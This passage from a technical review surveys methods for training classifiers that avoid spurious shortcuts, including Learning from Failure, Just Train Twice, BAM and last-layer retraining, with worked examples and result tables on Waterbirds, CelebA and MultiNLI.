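where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to the parameters θ is −p^(q−1) · dp/dθ, while the derivative of −log p is −(1/p) · dp/dθ. The gradient is therefore the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, a factor close to 1 when the model already fits the example and close to 0 when it does not.

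The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit, with q = 0.5.

| p | Ordinary loss | Generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

With the ordinary loss, an example that the model gets badly wrong (probability p = 0.01 on the correct label) influences training about ten times as much as one it gets right (p = 0.9). With generalized cross-entropy, the two have about equal influence, and aligned examples are far more numerous. In the linear toy model, the conflicting examples eventually reduce the weight on the shortcut again. Generalized cross-entropy weakens this effect, so the biased model keeps relying on the shortcut for longer.

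The weight of an example in the main model's training is

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_main),

where CE stands for each model's cross-entropy loss on the example. Suppose the main model is undecided between two classes, so its loss is 0.69. If the biased model gives the right label a probability of 5%, its loss is 3.00 and the weight is 0.81. If it gives the right label 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.07. The conflicting example then counts about 12 times as much as the aligned one.

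If the two models have the same loss on an example, its weight is one half. Two networks trained in much the same way have similar losses, so most weights stay near one half, which amounts to standard training. This probably explains why the biased model needs generalized cross-entropy. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, the main model scored 49.9% on the coloured digits, no better than standard training. With generalized cross-entropy, the main model scored 74.0%.

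The main results below are for test sets in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. In the Corrupted CIFAR-10 training set, each of the ten object classes mostly appears with its own type of image distortion.

| Aligned share of training data | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
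| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

A network trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10 images without the correlation reached 80.0%. When 99% of the training images followed the correlation, the method therefore closed about half of the gap on the digits and a third on the objects.

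Learning from Failure made the network about equally accurate with and without the shortcut, partly by making it less accurate on images where the shortcut works. One in ten of the digit test images has the digit's usual colour. On the other nine tenths, Nam and colleagues report accuracy of 44.8% with standard training and 74.2% with their method. Combined with the overall averages, these figures imply that standard training got almost every image with the usual colour right, while Learning from Failure got only about 72% of them right.

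On CelebA, average accuracy across the combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 70.3% to 84.2%. When the label was heavy makeup instead of hair colour, accuracy rose less, from 62.0% to 66.2%. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions in other places, where accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

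Real images often contain several shortcuts, and one biased model may not learn them all. In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) trained a network on digit images with up to seven misleading features and found that texture was easiest to read from the early layers, and position and scale from the last ones. Their method therefore attaches a biased and a debiased classifier at each of four depths and combines the debiased answers. It reuses the loss and weights of Learning from Failure, but the printed weight formula has the main model's loss in the numerator. That would give more weight to the aligned examples, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

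### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped both the special loss and the simultaneous training. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model by standard training, but stop it after T passes through the data.
2. Collect all the training examples that it gets wrong. This is the error set, E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E k times and every other example once.
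4. Train a new model on this set by standard training, and keep it.

The final model therefore minimises

k · (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples).

Early stopping limits the first model to what it learns quickly. If k = 1, the result is standard training.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues developed group DRO to minimise the loss of the worst group. It needs a group label for every training example, so its worst-group accuracy is an approximate upper limit for the method. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

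| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

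Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks because, according to Liu and colleagues, simply balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO there.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 training examples, of which 950 are aligned and 50 conflicting. Suppose the early model gets 45 of the conflicting examples wrong, and 19 of the aligned ones. The error set then has 64 members. With k = 20, the total weights are:

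| Examples | In the error set | Not in the error set | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 45 × 20 = 900 | 5 | 905 |
| Aligned | 19 × 20 = 380 | 931 | 1,311 |

The conflicting examples' share of the training weight rises from 5% to 905/2,216, or about 41%, so following the shortcut now gives the main model a much higher training loss. The early model misses only 2% of the aligned examples, but there are so many aligned examples that these misses still make up 30% of the error set.

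### Aligned mistakes matter too

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that those 19 aligned examples are not a flaw in the method, even though the aim was to find the conflicting ones.

For Waterbirds, the first model trained for 60 passes, and k was 100. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it must have held about 257 images. Waterbirds on water make up about 22% of the training data and were 2.4 times as common in the error set, so they must have made up slightly more than half of it, even though their background suggests the right label. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, which probably inclines an early model to answer "landbird". After upweighting, the error set carried 85% of the training weight, though it held only about 5% of the images.

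When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They also used group labels to upweight all the conflicting examples and no others. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. So a perfect detector of conflicting examples would have made the method worse, at least with a single upweight factor.

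Two further experiments seem to disagree about whether the particular examples matter. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one with the same bird type and background cost only 0.7 points. But replacing the aligned images with random aligned ones did much more harm, as did replacing the whole error set with random training images. (Random replacements for the conflicting images lowered accuracy only slightly.)

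The balance of labels probably explains this. Nearly all the aligned images in the error set were waterbirds, whereas about three quarters of all aligned training images are landbirds. A random aligned replacement is therefore usually a landbird on land, which the model already classifies well. Swapping images within the same group leaves the balance unchanged.

Some of the method's success therefore comes from giving more weight to the rarer class. On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi's class-weighted baseline scores about 8.5 points higher than Liu and colleagues' standard training. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but class balance could account for more than half of the 14-point gain. MultiNLI's classes are equally common, so the method can't benefit from balancing them. It gained 4.7 points there, and examples from the worst group were only about twice as common in the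 error set as in the data.

The error set also has to stay fixed for a while. Liu and colleagues tried updating it with the main model's current errors during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 77.1% with updates every 10. They leave the reason open, but conflicting examples may lose their extra weight as soon as the main model fits them, allowing it to relearn the shortcut.

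### When to stop the early model

If the first model stops training too early, it has not learned even the shortcut well, and its errors carry little information. If it trains for too long, it also fits the examples that conflict with the shortcut, and no errors are left to upweight. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when Liu and colleagues stopped after 40 to 60 passes through the training data, and lower when they stopped earlier or later. They chose the stopping time using a validation set with group labels. The best stopping time varies a great deal between datasets, and for CelebA it was a single pass.

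Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose a method called BAM that makes the stopping time less important. In the first stage, they give each training example i its own adjustable vector bᵢ, with one number per class. They add it to the network's logits f(xᵢ), so the loss becomes

loss(f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, yᵢ),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. All the vectors start at zero, and gradient descent trains them together with the network.

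Thousands of aligned examples push the network toward the same shortcut, so the network fits them quickly and their private vectors stay small. Few other examples push the network in the same direction as a conflicting example, so its label is fitted mostly by its private vector. The example then has little loss left and contributes little gradient to the network. The effect grows with the square of λ, because λ multiplies both the gradient that reaches bᵢ and the contribution of bᵢ to the output. The added logits here keep the biased model from learning the exceptions, whereas in a product of experts they keep the main model from learning the shortcut.

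At the end of this stage, Li, Liu and Hu discard the vectors and collect the examples that the network gets wrong without them. They then upweight those examples and continue training the same network. At every stopping time they tried, this gave better worst-group accuracy than starting a new network.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for long first stages. With λ = 0, the vectors have no effect.

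| Passes in the first stage | λ = 0 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82.2% | 84.7% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 75.2% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| 120 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 86.9% | 88.5% |

Without the vectors (λ = 0), 40 extra passes lowered the result by 13 points, while with λ = 70 they barely changed it. The vectors matter much less when the designers can pick the best settings, which gave 87.1% with λ = 0 and between 88.6% and 90.2% with all the larger values tested. BAM's main benefit is therefore that its results depend less on choosing a good stopping time.

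The same team also proposes a way to decide when to stop the second stage and which settings to use without group labels. They compute validation accuracy for each class and choose the point where these accuracies differ least. With more than two classes, they average the differences over all pairs of classes. The table compares worst-group accuracy under this rule with worst-group accuracy after tuning on group labels. The team reran Just Train Twice to get the figures shown for it.

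| Dataset | Just Train Twice, group labels | BAM, group labels | BAM, class-difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

These are good results for a rule that needs no knowledge of the shortcut. However, BAM improves on Just Train Twice by only 1.6 to 4.8 points, while the reruns of Just Train Twice differ from the original figures by as much as 8 points (on CivilComments).

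The rule's justification also holds in only one direction. Li, Liu and Hu prove that if all the groups have similar accuracy, then so do the classes, but the classes can have similar accuracy even when the groups do not. Suppose that 95% of the examples in each of two classes are aligned with the shortcut and a model always follows it. The model scores 95% on both classes, a difference of zero, and 0% on the worst group. Li, Liu and Hu found that a small class difference went with high worst-group accuracy in every setting they tested, including when they varied the balance of classes and groups. But they add the condition that the difference must not hover around the same value during training, which it could do in a dataset as symmetric as this one.

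### Wrong labels

Suppose we add 30 mislabeled examples to the 1,000 in the worked example, and the early model gets all 30 wrong. They join the error set, and upweighting gives them 30 × 20 = 600 units of weight. They are then 3% of the data but 600/2,816, or 21%, of the training weight. The conflicting examples' share of the weight falls from 41% to 32%.

The early model probably gets most mislabelled examples wrong. Judged only by background and label, a waterbird on water mislabelled "landbird" looks the same as a real landbird on water, so a model that follows the background gets both wrong. Upweighting the real landbird helps the main model learn to look at the bird, but upweighting the mislabelled waterbird trains it to classify that kind of bird as a landbird. Products of experts have a similar weakness, but an upweight factor of 100 makes it worse.

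BAM's error set should include mislabelled examples along with the conflicting ones, despite its private vectors. Earlier researchers introduced these vectors to stop a network from memorising wrong labels, but BAM uses them to find the examples that the network has not memorised, and then upweights them all.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, try to filter the error set before upweighting it. They take the network's internal representation of each example, from the last layer before the logits, and measure its distance from the average of its labelled class. The measure they use, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for the class being more spread out in some directions than in others. Examples that lie improbably far away count as outliers and lose their extra weight. (The printed test has its inequality the wrong way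 round, so that it would flag the ordinary examples.)

They tested the filter on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset in which claims with a negation are mostly false. The worst group in FEVER is true claims with a negation. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
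| Just Train Twice | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| With outliers removed | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

The filter removed about 2,000 examples from each error set. It raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.8 points and average accuracy on FEVER by 0.6 points, and both differences were statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues read 100 outliers and 100 other training examples from each dataset to see what the filter was finding. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers had wrong labels, against 1 of the others. One claim dated a song to 1968 and was labeled "supported", although the evidence gave 1998. In MultiNLI, 10 of the outliers and 4 of the others had wrong labels. So the filter finds some wrong labels, but at least three quarters of the outliers they read in each dataset were labeled correctly.

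It is also unclear whether removing wrong labels caused the improvement. Most of the outliers came from the "supported" and "entailment" classes, whose accuracy did not improve, and the groups that did improve contained few or no outliers. Chen and colleagues also tried upweight factors only up to 4, which limited the damage wrong labels could do. The method is untested at the factors of 50 or 100 used in the image experiments. In the worked example, a filter would have to pick out 30 wrong labels from 94 errors without also discarding the 45 conflicting examples, which may also look unusual for their class.

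### Training on a selected tenth of the data

In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi proposed a method that selects examples instead of upweighting them. It combines several of the ideas above:

1. Train a biased model. After each pass, give every example a new weight of exp(−loss/median loss), so that examples with a low loss count for more.
2. Freeze it and train a second model in a product of experts with it.
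3. Give each example two scores, which are its average loss over the course of training under the biased model and under the second model.
4. Sort the examples into two clusters using the biased model's losses. Take the high-loss cluster first, up to the planned size of the subset.
5. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster, and train a new model on the subset by standard training with equally weighted classes.

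The first score is meant to measure how hard the shortcut is to use on an example, and the second how hard the intended feature is to use. A single loss mixes the two, since a common-looking waterbird on land can have a higher loss than a very unusual one on water. To check the second score, Fazla and Hashemi trained a model on images of the birds with the backgrounds removed. For the 100 images with the highest second scores, this model's scores were close to the second scores (a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 is the maximum).

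When the subset is small, step 5 draws low-loss examples from across the range of second scores to keep some variety. When the subset is larger, it takes the examples with the lowest second scores and leaves out those with an easy shortcut and a difficult intended feature. Fazla and Hashemi report that Mulchandani and Kim (2025) had already shown, using group labels, that removing a few such examples considerably improves worst-group accuracy.

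The main experiments keep 10% of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. The "hardest tenth" contains the examples with the highest EL2N, a common score for how badly a model predicts an example.

| Dataset | All data, classes weighted equally | Random tenth | Hardest tenth | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% |
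| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% |

Keeping only the hardest examples worked well on Waterbirds, but on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B it did much worse than a random choice. Selecting only for mistakes can evidently fail badly, which tests on Waterbirds alone would not have shown. The two-score selection did best of the three on every dataset. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, it came within a point of a random tenth that Fazla and Hashemi balanced using group labels.

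Among the older methods, Just Train Twice had a reported worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 74.0% on Colored MNIST, and Learning from Failure had 75.2% and 77.0%. These figures come from earlier papers, not from reruns under the same conditions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The selection also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%. It saves computing time only if people reuse the subset, because finding the subset requires training two models on all the data.

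Wrong labels could do more harm in a small subset than in an upweighted dataset. If the high-loss cluster in the worked example were the same 94 errors, all of them would fit in a subset of 103 examples, a tenth of the 1,030. The 30 mislabelled ones would then make up 29% of the final model's training data.

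## Do these methods remove the shortcut, or only raise the score?

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice need no group labels for the training data. But researchers usually use worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose both methods' settings, such as when to stop the first model and how heavily to upweight its errors. To compute that accuracy, they need a group label for every validation example, so they must already know what the shortcut is.

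Choosing a model by average accuracy tends to give the wrong one, because on data like the training data, a model that follows the shortcut usually scores higher than one that ignores it.

### What the validation labels are worth

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much worst-group accuracy falls without group labels in validation. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times, and averaged worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They compared the published methods with simple balancing by reweighting or subsampling. Reweighting draws training examples so that every class, or every group, appears equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is as small as the smallest.

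In the table, the last column subtracts the loss they report when they chose settings by average accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighted classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
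| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Without group labels in the validation set, Just Train Twice lost 19.7 points and ended below standard training. Group DRO had a group label for every training example, yet it scored 65.6% when its settings were chosen by average accuracy. Standard training scored 73.5% with group labels only in the validation set. On these datasets, group labels therefore matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

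Even with validation labels, Just Train Twice beat standard training by only 0.6 points on average, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported gains of 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. Most of the difference comes from a stronger baseline. Standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA once it had the same tuning budget as the other methods. Much of the published advantage therefore depended on a weak comparison, though the new results are too noisy to show that the method is useless (the standard deviation for Just Train Twice on CelebA was 7.7 points).

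Reweighting the classes scored 2.1 points higher than Just Train Twice on average, took about half the training time and had two fewer settings to tune. Subsampling the groups was the best method on Waterbirds, at 89.1%, although it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each of the four groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

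Balancing was not always the best method. Subsampling the classes did worse than standard training on average, perhaps because it can discard most of a rare group by chance. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0%, while the best balancing method reached 69.6%. Only about 7% of MultiNLI pairs have a negation in the second sentence, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing discards too much useful data for the sake of correcting a mild shortcut.

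A small labelled validation set costs little and is enough to get good results, but there is a better use for it than tuning Just Train Twice. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites results for Just Train Twice with only 5% of the usual validation labels. Its score did not drop on CelebA, but fell from 86.7% to 76.0% on Waterbirds. Nam, Kim and colleagues instead train a network to predict the shortcut's value, using the labelled examples and the network's own confident predictions on the training data, and then run group DRO on the predicted groups. With 5% of the validation labels, this came within about two points of fully labelled group DRO on all four datasets.

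Another defence is that some methods avoid group labels altogether. BAM scored at most 3.4 points lower when tuned with its class-difference rule than when tuned on group labels. Published comparisons do not always record correctly which methods used group labels, though. Li and colleagues list four scores for Just Train Twice as obtained without group labels in validation, while the 2022 paper by Nam and colleagues lists the same four scores among methods that used them. Liu and colleagues did use them, so a table that lists these scores as obtained without group labels understates the advantage of a method that doesn't use them.

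### What a probe finds in a debiased model

A higher score on HANS shows that a model's answers have changed, but not what happened to the shortcut inside it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked for the shortcut with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a frozen network's internal representation.

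Their linear probes took as input the vector that BERT passes to its final classification layer. Each predicted a yes-or-no property of a sentence pair, such as whether the second sentence contains a negative word or whether all its words also occur in the first. Yes and no pairs were equally common, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe with enough examples can learn a property that the representation barely contains. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also counted the bits needed to send the answers to someone who already has the representations. For n examples with K possible answers, the compression is

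C = n · log₂K / L,

where L is the number of bits needed. Sending 10,000 yes-or-no answers takes 10,000 bits if the representations say nothing about them. If 2,500 bits are enough, C is 4. A higher value means that the property is easier to extract.

The table shows results for the word-overlap shortcut in models trained on MNLI. The HANS column covers only sentence pairs whose words overlap but where the first sentence does not entail the second. All the biased models here are TinyBERT.

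| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, frozen biased model | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, trained together | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, frozen biased model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

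Standard training made word overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. Strengthening the correction by raising γ in the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 made overlap even easier to extract, as measured by compression. Nine probes for other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, showed little difference between debiased and ordinary models, so the effect seems specific to the shortcut.

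The general pattern is less certain than these results suggest. Across three datasets and several shortcuts, six of the seven correlations between compression and improvement on harder test data were positive. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. On SNLI, two methods improved HANS accuracy while making word overlap harder to extract than it was from the ordinary model.

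A network can also encode a feature without using it. Suppose its final representation has two coordinates, (i, s), where i is the intended feature and s is the shortcut. A final layer with weights (1, 0) does not use the shortcut, yet a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers it perfectly. A probe can therefore show that the shortcut is present in the representation, but not how much it affects the answer, which depends on the final layer.

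Why would debiasing make the shortcut *easier* to extract, though? The weights in the debiased focal loss suggest one possibility. Suppose there are two classes, and the biased model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of b and is right that often. Aligned examples then make up a share b of the data and each has weight (1 − b)^γ. Conflicting examples make up the remaining 1 − b and each has weight b^γ. The total weight of the conflicting examples, divided by that of the aligned ones, is

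(b/(1 − b))^(γ−1).

At γ = 1, the two totals are equal and the shortcut does not predict the label. At γ = 2 and b = 0.9, the ratio is 9, so the shortcut points to the wrong label nine times out of ten in the weighted data. The main model can then lower its loss by learning to predict the opposite of what the shortcut indicates, which requires representing the shortcut clearly. An overconfident biased model has a similar effect in a product of experts, where the main model learns to subtract the shortcut.

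Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, and real biased models behave less neatly. If it is right, it affects how to interpret their HANS results, because a model that treats word overlap as evidence *against* entailment also scores high on non-entailed pairs. Sanh and colleagues reported lower accuracy on entailed pairs, which is consistent with their model doing this to some extent.

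Defenders can answer that the aim was always better predictions, and that a model needs to know about words like "not" to understand a sentence. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that making the shortcut easier to extract is not necessarily harmful. But their evidence rules out the stronger claim that these methods work by removing the shortcut from the representation. A debiased encoder reused for another task will probably still contain the shortcut.

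### Did the network lack the intended feature?

If a network can encode a shortcut without using it, it might also encode the intended feature while relying on the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in 2022 with last-layer retraining. They took a network trained in the standard way, froze its encoder (the part that turns an input into a vector of features), and trained a new last layer on examples balanced across groups. A linear layer can only combine features that the encoder supplies, so if it performs well on every group, the encoder must contain something close to the intended feature.

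Li and colleagues try to do the same without group labels, by correcting the frozen encoder's output with one linear map:

1. Compute the average feature vector of each class on the validation data.
2. Within each class, separate the examples that lie closer to another class's average from those closest to their own.
3. Average each of the two sets, and take the midpoint as the unbiased class average.
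4. Learn a multiplier and an offset for each coordinate that move every example toward its class's midpoint.
5. Train a new last layer on the corrected vectors, drawing equally from the two sets.

A small example shows why the midpoint helps. The first coordinate is the shortcut, with strength 2, and the second is the intended feature, with strength 1. If 90% of examples are aligned, the average for class +1 is (1.6, 1), and the average for class −1 is (−1.6, −1). A conflicting example of class +1 sits at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 12.96 to its own class average and 4.16 to the other, so step 2 picks it out. The midpoint between this example and an aligned one at (2, 1) is (0, 1), where the shortcut coordinate is 0. The best map then multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 1.

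The table gives worst-group accuracy as Li and colleagues report it.

| Dataset | Standard training | Last layer retrained, with group labels | Linear correction, no group labels | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 92.9% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 88.3% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 70.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |

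On the two image datasets, a new last layer closes nearly all the gap to group DRO or surpasses it. The ordinary network had therefore encoded enough about birds and hair to classify the worst group well, but its last layer gave the shortcut too much weight. The linear correction takes seconds to fit once the features are available. Its large lead over group DRO on CivilComments is doubtful, since published group DRO figures on that dataset range from 69.1% to 80.4%, probably because researchers define the groups differently.

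In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the network. They left the encoder's weights unchanged and learned a switch for each neuron or filter that either keeps its output or sets it to zero. They trained the switches to predict the label while making the shortcut hard to recover from the encoder's output. In the main experiments, they used shortcut labels to give conflicting examples more weight. With ten classes and 99% of the data aligned, each conflicting example counts 891 times as much as an aligned one.

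For handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, this raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 88.9% to 96.1% when 99% of training images were aligned, and from 66.1% to 90.8% when 99.7% were. Removing filters at random, or removing those with the smallest weights, never beat the original network. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 89.7% with shortcut labels and to 87.5% when an early model's predictions replaced those labels, though the latter figure comes from the three best runs.

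The subnetworks have limits. On the distorted object images of Corrupted CIFAR-10, they beat the original network when 95% or 98% of the training data was aligned, but not at 99% or 99.5%. On digits with two colour shortcuts at once, accuracy on images that conflict with both rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%. The choice of subnetwork also depends on validation data. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 80.4% when De Moura Matos and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best switches, and 67.9% when they took the final ones.

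These results are evidence against a strong version of the simplicity-bias claim, in which the easy feature stops a network from learning the harder one at all. They fit a weaker version, in which the network learns both but relies mainly on the easy one. However, most of the encoders had already been trained on large general collections of images or text, so they may have learned the intended feature then and kept it when trained on the biased data. The coloured-digit experiment is better evidence because it used a small network with no such pretraining mentioned. But choosing which filters to keep is also a form of training, and it may build part of the feature instead of just uncovering it. Learning switches for an untrained network would show how much of the feature this process builds.

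The evidence also covers only partial correlation, where at least a few examples conflict with the shortcut. Under complete correlation there are no such examples, so the formula that De Moura Matos and colleagues use to weight them would divide by zero, and the linear correction would have no second set of examples to average. The composites of digits and photographs therefore remain the main evidence for the strong version, but Shah and colleagues measured how the logits changed, which shows what the network used and not everything it encoded. A direct test would train an encoder under complete correlation and then fit a new last layer on some conflicting examples.

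Retraining the last layer does not always work under partial correlation either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that on language inference it did not make BERT more robust and lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points. A product of experts with extra group weighting, which updates the whole network, raised HANS accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. This is the best defense of the biased-model methods, because the encoder itself has to change when it does not represent the intended feature in a form that a linear layer can use.

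### Checking which shortcut a model uses

Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the answer, are a common check, but people can easily read them to suit their expectations. In Li and colleagues' main CelebA task, the label is hair colour. They report as a success that their ordinary CelebA model focused on the hair and their debiased model on the face. Unless these heat maps come from another experiment in which they swapped the label and the shortcut, the ordinary model was focusing on the right part of the image.

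A more direct test is to change the suspected shortcut, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer moves. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this for text:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
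3. A screening step keeps those for which the classifier predicts the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The classifier scores each example before and after the edit. The pattern counts as a shortcut in use if the probability of its associated label falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant.

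On MNLI, the procedure found ten patterns, including the known word-overlap and negation shortcuts. BERT used nine of them. RoBERTa, a model of the same type with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. Neither model used it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model relies on it.

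As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the test on film reviews, where words of praise or complaint correlate with the label because they express the sentiment being classified. It flagged none of the 13 patterns they could test. This result is correct, but the rules of the test make it likely, because an edit has to preserve the sentiment and so will usually leave or add other words that express the same opinion.

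The edits are the weakest part. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six each moved the probability from near 1 to near 0, they alone would shift the average by about 0.06, twice the 0.03 threshold, so an effect only slightly above the threshold proves little. When an example contains several patterns, the editor also removes them together, which can exaggerate the effect of each. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed only one pattern at a time on CivilComments, nine of BERT's ten patterns still passed.

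The verified patterns can also replace hand-written group labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by these nine patterns gave 71.8% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, compared with 59.0% for standard training and a published 70.1% with human labels. The patterns covered six of the dataset's eight demographic identities, missing "male" and "female".

Researchers can run the same edits on a model before and after debiasing to measure how much of a shortcut's effect remains. But the method only finds shortcuts that can be written in a line of code, such as a word list or a length threshold. It would miss a preference for a certain topic or writing style, and there is no equivalent yet for shortcuts based on the background of a photograph.

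## How can models be trained to disagree when every labelled example fits the shortcut?

Upweighting an early model's mistakes works only if some labelled examples conflict with the shortcut, so it fails when the shortcut fits every example. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by deleting every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set. After training on what remained, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 26.5% and group DRO reached 47.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

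Another approach is to train several models that all fit the labelled data but may generalise differently. Each is a hypothesis about what the labels mean. If one model relies on the background and another on the bird, a little extra information is enough to choose between them, which is called disambiguation. Getting the models to differ is the hard part.

### Why different random seeds are not enough

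The obvious method is an ordinary ensemble, in which the same network is trained several times from different random starting weights. The linear toy model shows why this fails. Under complete correlation, every gradient step adds a positive multiple of (β_c, β_s), the strengths of the intended feature and the shortcut, to the weights. Whatever the random seed, the final weights are

(starting weights) + s · (β_c, β_s),

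where s is a number that grows during training. Suppose β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and s = 5. Models whose weights all start within 0.1 of zero then end within 0.1 of (5, 10). On a conflicting example, the intended feature contributes about 5 to the output and the shortcut about 20 in the opposite direction, so every model gets it wrong, and so does their average.

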